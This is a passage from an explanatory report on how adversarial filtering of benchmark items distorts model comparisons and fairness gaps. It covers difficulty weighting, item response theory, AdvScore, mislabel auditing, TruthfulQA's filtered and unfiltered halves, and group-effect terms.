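Article 10 also requires providers to consider the geographical setting in which people will use the system. This matters because, as the Boston mortgage experiment illustrates, a lender could test a model in one part of a city and find a much larger gap in another. Black and colleagues argue that US proposals on AI don't do enough to address this problem, and recommend that developers give customers an easy way to test fairness on their own data.

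The rule covers data used for particular high-risk systems, so it doesn't require a research benchmark such as BBQ to be representative. It also doesn't apply yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

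## Methods that correct for the filter

Testers can partly correct the distortion a filter causes in scores by adjusting for item difficulty, publishing some of the items the filter rejected, or selecting items with different models from the ones they score. Most of these methods help compare models, but fewer help measure a gap between groups, and adjusting for difficulty can hide such a gap.

### Comparing models at equal difficulty

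A harder test can make a good model look weak. Suppose a pool contains 800 easy items and 200 hard ones. Someone tests model X on the whole pool, then tests model Y on a harder set with equal numbers of easy and hard items:

| | Correct on easy items | Correct on hard items | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, on the pool | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Model Y, on the harder set | 95% | 50% | 72.5% |

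Y's overall score is 11.5 points lower, but Y does just as well on the easy items and better on the hard ones. Weighting Y's results by the pool's mix of easy and hard items gives 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86 per cent, two points more than X's score.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues do the same calculation with five bands of difficulty, based on the average error of earlier models. They also plot a model's accuracy in each band and recommend reporting this curve instead of a single average.

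The method can also show whether training on hard items has made a model worse. The researchers trained their CIFAR10 networks on a mix of half randomly sampled images and half the hardest images available. This training did little harm to the network whose accuracy the calculation recovered almost exactly. It scored 76.7 per cent on the ordinary test, compared with 77.1 per cent for the same kind of network trained on ordinary data.

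A simpler network scored 43.2 per cent on the ordinary test after ordinary training, but 33.8 per cent after training on the harder mix, a real loss of more than nine points. The weighted calculation put the latter score at 33.6 per cent using the harder test alone, so it would have shown this loss without a second test.

The calculation needs a representative sample of the pool in each band, which a failure screen doesn't provide. If the builder in the first example had kept only the hard items that one adversary model got wrong, Y might have answered 30 per cent of them correctly instead of 50. The calculation would then put Y at 82 per cent on the pool, below X. If a screen removes every item in a band, the calculation has no accuracy figure to weight for that band.

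A single difficulty rating also can't describe models with different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two models that differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761. One was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction, so their ranking depends on how many items of each type a filter keeps.

### Item response theory and AdvScore

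Average error is a crude measure of difficulty, because a hard question and a badly written one can have the same error rate. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, also takes account of who answers correctly. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

where β is the skill of the person or model, θ is the difficulty of the question, and γ is how sharply the question separates higher skill from lower. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50 per cent. When skill is one unit higher, the probability is 73 per cent if γ is 1 and 95 per cent if γ is 3.

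Sung and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two questions. "Who founded Tbilisi?" is hard but clear, so skilled people get it right more often. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, so skill helps little and γ is close to zero.

They use the theory to calculate AdvScore, which measures whether a question is still harder for models than for people. They estimate the skills of people and models on the same scale, then calculate three quantities for each question:

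- **Margin (μ):** the probability that a typical skilled person answers correctly, minus the same probability for a typical skilled model. "Skilled" means above the average of one's own group.
- **Ambiguity (δ):** how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly.
- **Ranking power (κ):** how well the question separates higher skill from lower, on a scale from 0 to 1.

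The score is μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ). A question with a margin of 0.2, an ambiguity of 0.1 and a ranking power of 0.5 scores 0.27. A dataset's score is the average over its questions:

| Dataset | Margin | Ambiguity | Ranking power | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

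By this measure, only AdvQA and TrickMe were still adversarial. TrickMe had the highest score against 2020 models but fell sharply over the next four years, while FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. The researchers built AdvQA themselves and used AdvScore to reward its writers, which partly explains why it ranks first. The newest models in the analysis date from 2024, so these scores don't show whether AdvQA is still harder for today's models than for people.

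When the margin is negative, the formula's division by 1 + δ moves the score towards zero, so an ambiguous question gets a better score than a clear one with the same margin. The ranking bonus can also be large for questions that are far too hard for every current model and so don't help to rank them. Ranking power is 1 − e^(−A), where A is the area under the curve γ²p(1 − p) and p is the probability of a correct answer at each level of skill. For a positive γ, this area is γ, whatever the question's difficulty.

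AdvScore helps a builder decide which questions to keep or retire. It doesn't recover a model's accuracy on the original pool, and it has no term for social groups.

#### Finding wrong labels

The two-parameter formula also assumes that a skilled enough model will give the official answer, which fails if that answer is wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) therefore adds a ceiling, the highest probability of agreeing with the official answer that any model can reach. The paper fits each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once at 0. If the fit is better at 0, stronger models are less likely to give the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong.

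When items from seven benchmarks were ranked by this test, using answers from 114 models, 95 per cent of the top 200 were mislabelled, compared with 72.5 per cent for a ranking based on the two-parameter formula. Language models provided the reference judgements, so these percentages partly reflect agreement among models.

A builder could use such a ranking to decide which items people should relabel first, but it is less useful after a strict failure screen. Land and Bikel had to leave out items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, because such items give the formula no information. A screen that keeps only the items every model fails creates the same problem, because none of its models answered those items correctly. The builder would need answers from other models or have to run the test before filtering.

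### Keeping the rejected items

A builder can avoid much of this estimation by publishing a random sample of the pool beside the filtered set. Researchers can then use the filtered set to find failures and the random sample to estimate rates. If the random sample contains enough items about each group, they can use it both to compare models and to measure the gap between groups. When the error rates for two groups are both near 10 per cent, measuring the gap to within three percentage points takes about 770 random items per group.

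*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends sampling with known probabilities whenever testers break scores down by group. Benchmark builders can do this because they choose which items to test. Companies that review real conversations often can't, because many of those conversations reach a reviewer through a complaint or an automatic flag.

If nobody recorded the selection probabilities, estimating them afterwards may correct only a small part of the error. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tested this on a measure of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. The rate was 50.7 per cent over all the questions but about 58 per cent among those the model answered correctly. Estimating each question's chance of selection from its number of reasoning steps,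 and weighting the results to compensate, closed 23 per cent of the gap. A more flexible estimate closed 34 per cent. Evidently, the number of steps didn't capture everything that determined which questions the model got right.

#### TruthfulQA's two halves

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early example of a benchmark with both filtered and unfiltered questions. It tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. The researchers wrote questions, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

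They published scores for all 817 questions and for the unfiltered ones, from which a reader can work out the scores for the filtered ones:

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 28.8 | 37.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 30.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 21.7 | 25.8 | 23.6 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (adversary model) | 14.4 | 28.4 | 20.9 |
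| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 38.6 | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 23.8 | 28.7 | 26.1 |

The scores are average truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the questions, the largest GPT-3 is the least truthful model in the table. On the unfiltered questions, it does slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter version, although a difference of 2.6 points on 380 questions could easily be chance. The filter therefore seems to account for the largest model's last place.

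The filter doesn't explain the study's main finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. On the unfiltered questions, the smallest GPT-3 scored more than nine points higher than the largest. The same pattern appears in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which were not used in the filtering. These were early models, and Lin and colleagues reported that newer ones already did better.

The penalty also depended on the prompt. With the prompt used for filtering, the largest GPT-3 scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. With four other prompts, the gap was about 5 to 8 points, similar to the gap for several models that weren't used as the filter. With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, the gap was less than two points, perhaps because the model often gave noncommittal answers, which count as truthful.

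The researchers wrote the unfiltered questions after learning what fooled GPT-3, so these questions are not a random sample of the rejected ones. They are a useful check on the ranking of models, but a reader can't combine them with the filtered questions to estimate how often GPT-3 would have failed on the original questions.

### Separating selection from scoring

Builders can also reduce a model's influence on its own test. Using more models in the filter shrinks the penalty to each one from its own answers, and using more varied models reduces the disadvantage for any one model family, as Li's experiments showed. Testers can go further by scoring only models that were not used in the filtering. This removes the effect of a model's own answers, but not of related models' answers.

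If testers include the filter models, Li recommends reporting those models' results separately and stating whether the scored answers are the same ones the filter used. Li also asks builders to name the panel's members and their lines, state how the rule treats ties, and publish each member's result on every candidate item. With those results, a reader can remove one model from the panel, work out which items would have stayed, and see whether a close comparison changes.

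Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested how much comparisons between nearly tied models depend on the choice of items. They split the organisations and people who had released the models into two halves. They used one half's models to find items that don't favour any family, such as Llama or Qwen, after accounting for overall ability. They then scored the other half's models on those items, with weights that preserved the original mix of topics and difficulty.

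The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of all pairs from different families swapping places. Among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, many more did:

| Benchmark | Close pairs that swapped places (%) | Typical figure for random items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1 | 18.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1 | 25.2 |
| MMLU | 40.7 | 16.3 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9 | 11.4 |
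| WinoGrande | 33.8 | 34.7 |

The random items had the same mix of topics and difficulty, so something other than topic or difficulty in the selected items changed the models' ranking on four of the five benchmarks. No model family gained consistently, which suggests that no single correction would work. A lead of less than one point on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better.

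Selecting items with models other than the ones being scored makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't make a gap between groups measurable. Even a large and varied panel of models filters out the items it answers correctly, and it may filter out a different share for each group. If all the models on the panel share a stereotype, adding more models that share it won't correct for it.

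### When difficulty correction hides a group gap

Correcting for item difficulty can remove a false group gap. If the items about one group contain longer sentences or more obscure facts, a model may do worse on them without treating the group differently. But if the items are harder because models are biased, the same correction removes evidence of that bias from the results.

Suppose a test has 1,000 counterfactual pairs, with one item about group A and one about group B in each. A model gets 5 per cent of easy items and 50 per cent of hard items wrong. On 200 of the pairs, a stereotype about group B turns an easy item into a hard one. Earlier models share the stereotype, so their average error rates those 200 items as hard:

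| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Items rated easy | 900 | 700 |
| Items rated hard | 100 | 300 |
| Actual error rate | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| Error rate if both groups had 80% easy items | 14% | 14% |

The real gap is nine percentage points, but the corrected estimate is zero. The model does equally well on both groups at every level of rated difficulty because the ratings already reflect the bias.

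Here the tester can solve the problem by giving both items in a pair the same rating, based on the version about group A. The 900 pairs rated easy then have an error rate of 5 per cent for A and 15 per cent for B, while the 100 hard pairs have a rate of 50 per cent for both. Weighting these results by the number of pairs gives the correct gap of nine points.

Research on translated tests shows how large such differences can be. In psychometrics, an item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) measured this by comparing how difficult the same questions were for language models in English and in other languages. On average across ten languages, 48.3 per cent of the items in a set of school mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions.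 On MMLU the average was 31.8 per cent, and the figure for Swahili was 69 per cent.

Poor translations or models' weaker command of the language could cause some of these differences. If a tester rated the difficulty of the Swahili questions separately and then compared languages at equal difficulty, much of the disadvantage for Swahili speakers could disappear from the results. Removing the items that function differently, as Zheng and Yang did for model families, would have a similar effect. Removing items is reasonable for comparing models, but in a fairness test it may discard the ones that reveal the problem.

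A tester can instead estimate the group's effect as a separate term:

log-odds of a correct answer = skill − difficulty − group effect

*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses related methods to test whether models that rate hate speech are stricter or more lenient depending on which group a comment is about. These methods can show bias as a separate result instead of absorbing it into the difficulty of the items.

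The extra term is not enough if each item concerns only one group and the tester estimates its difficulty from the same models' answers. Adding one unit to the difficulty of every item about group B and subtracting one from B's group effect leaves every prediction unchanged, so the tester can't tell from the data whether the model is biased or the items are harder. The tester needs outside information about difficulty. Counterfactual pairs can supply it if the two versions are equally hard. Difficulty ratings based on people's answers are another option, although people may share the stereotype the test is meant to detect.
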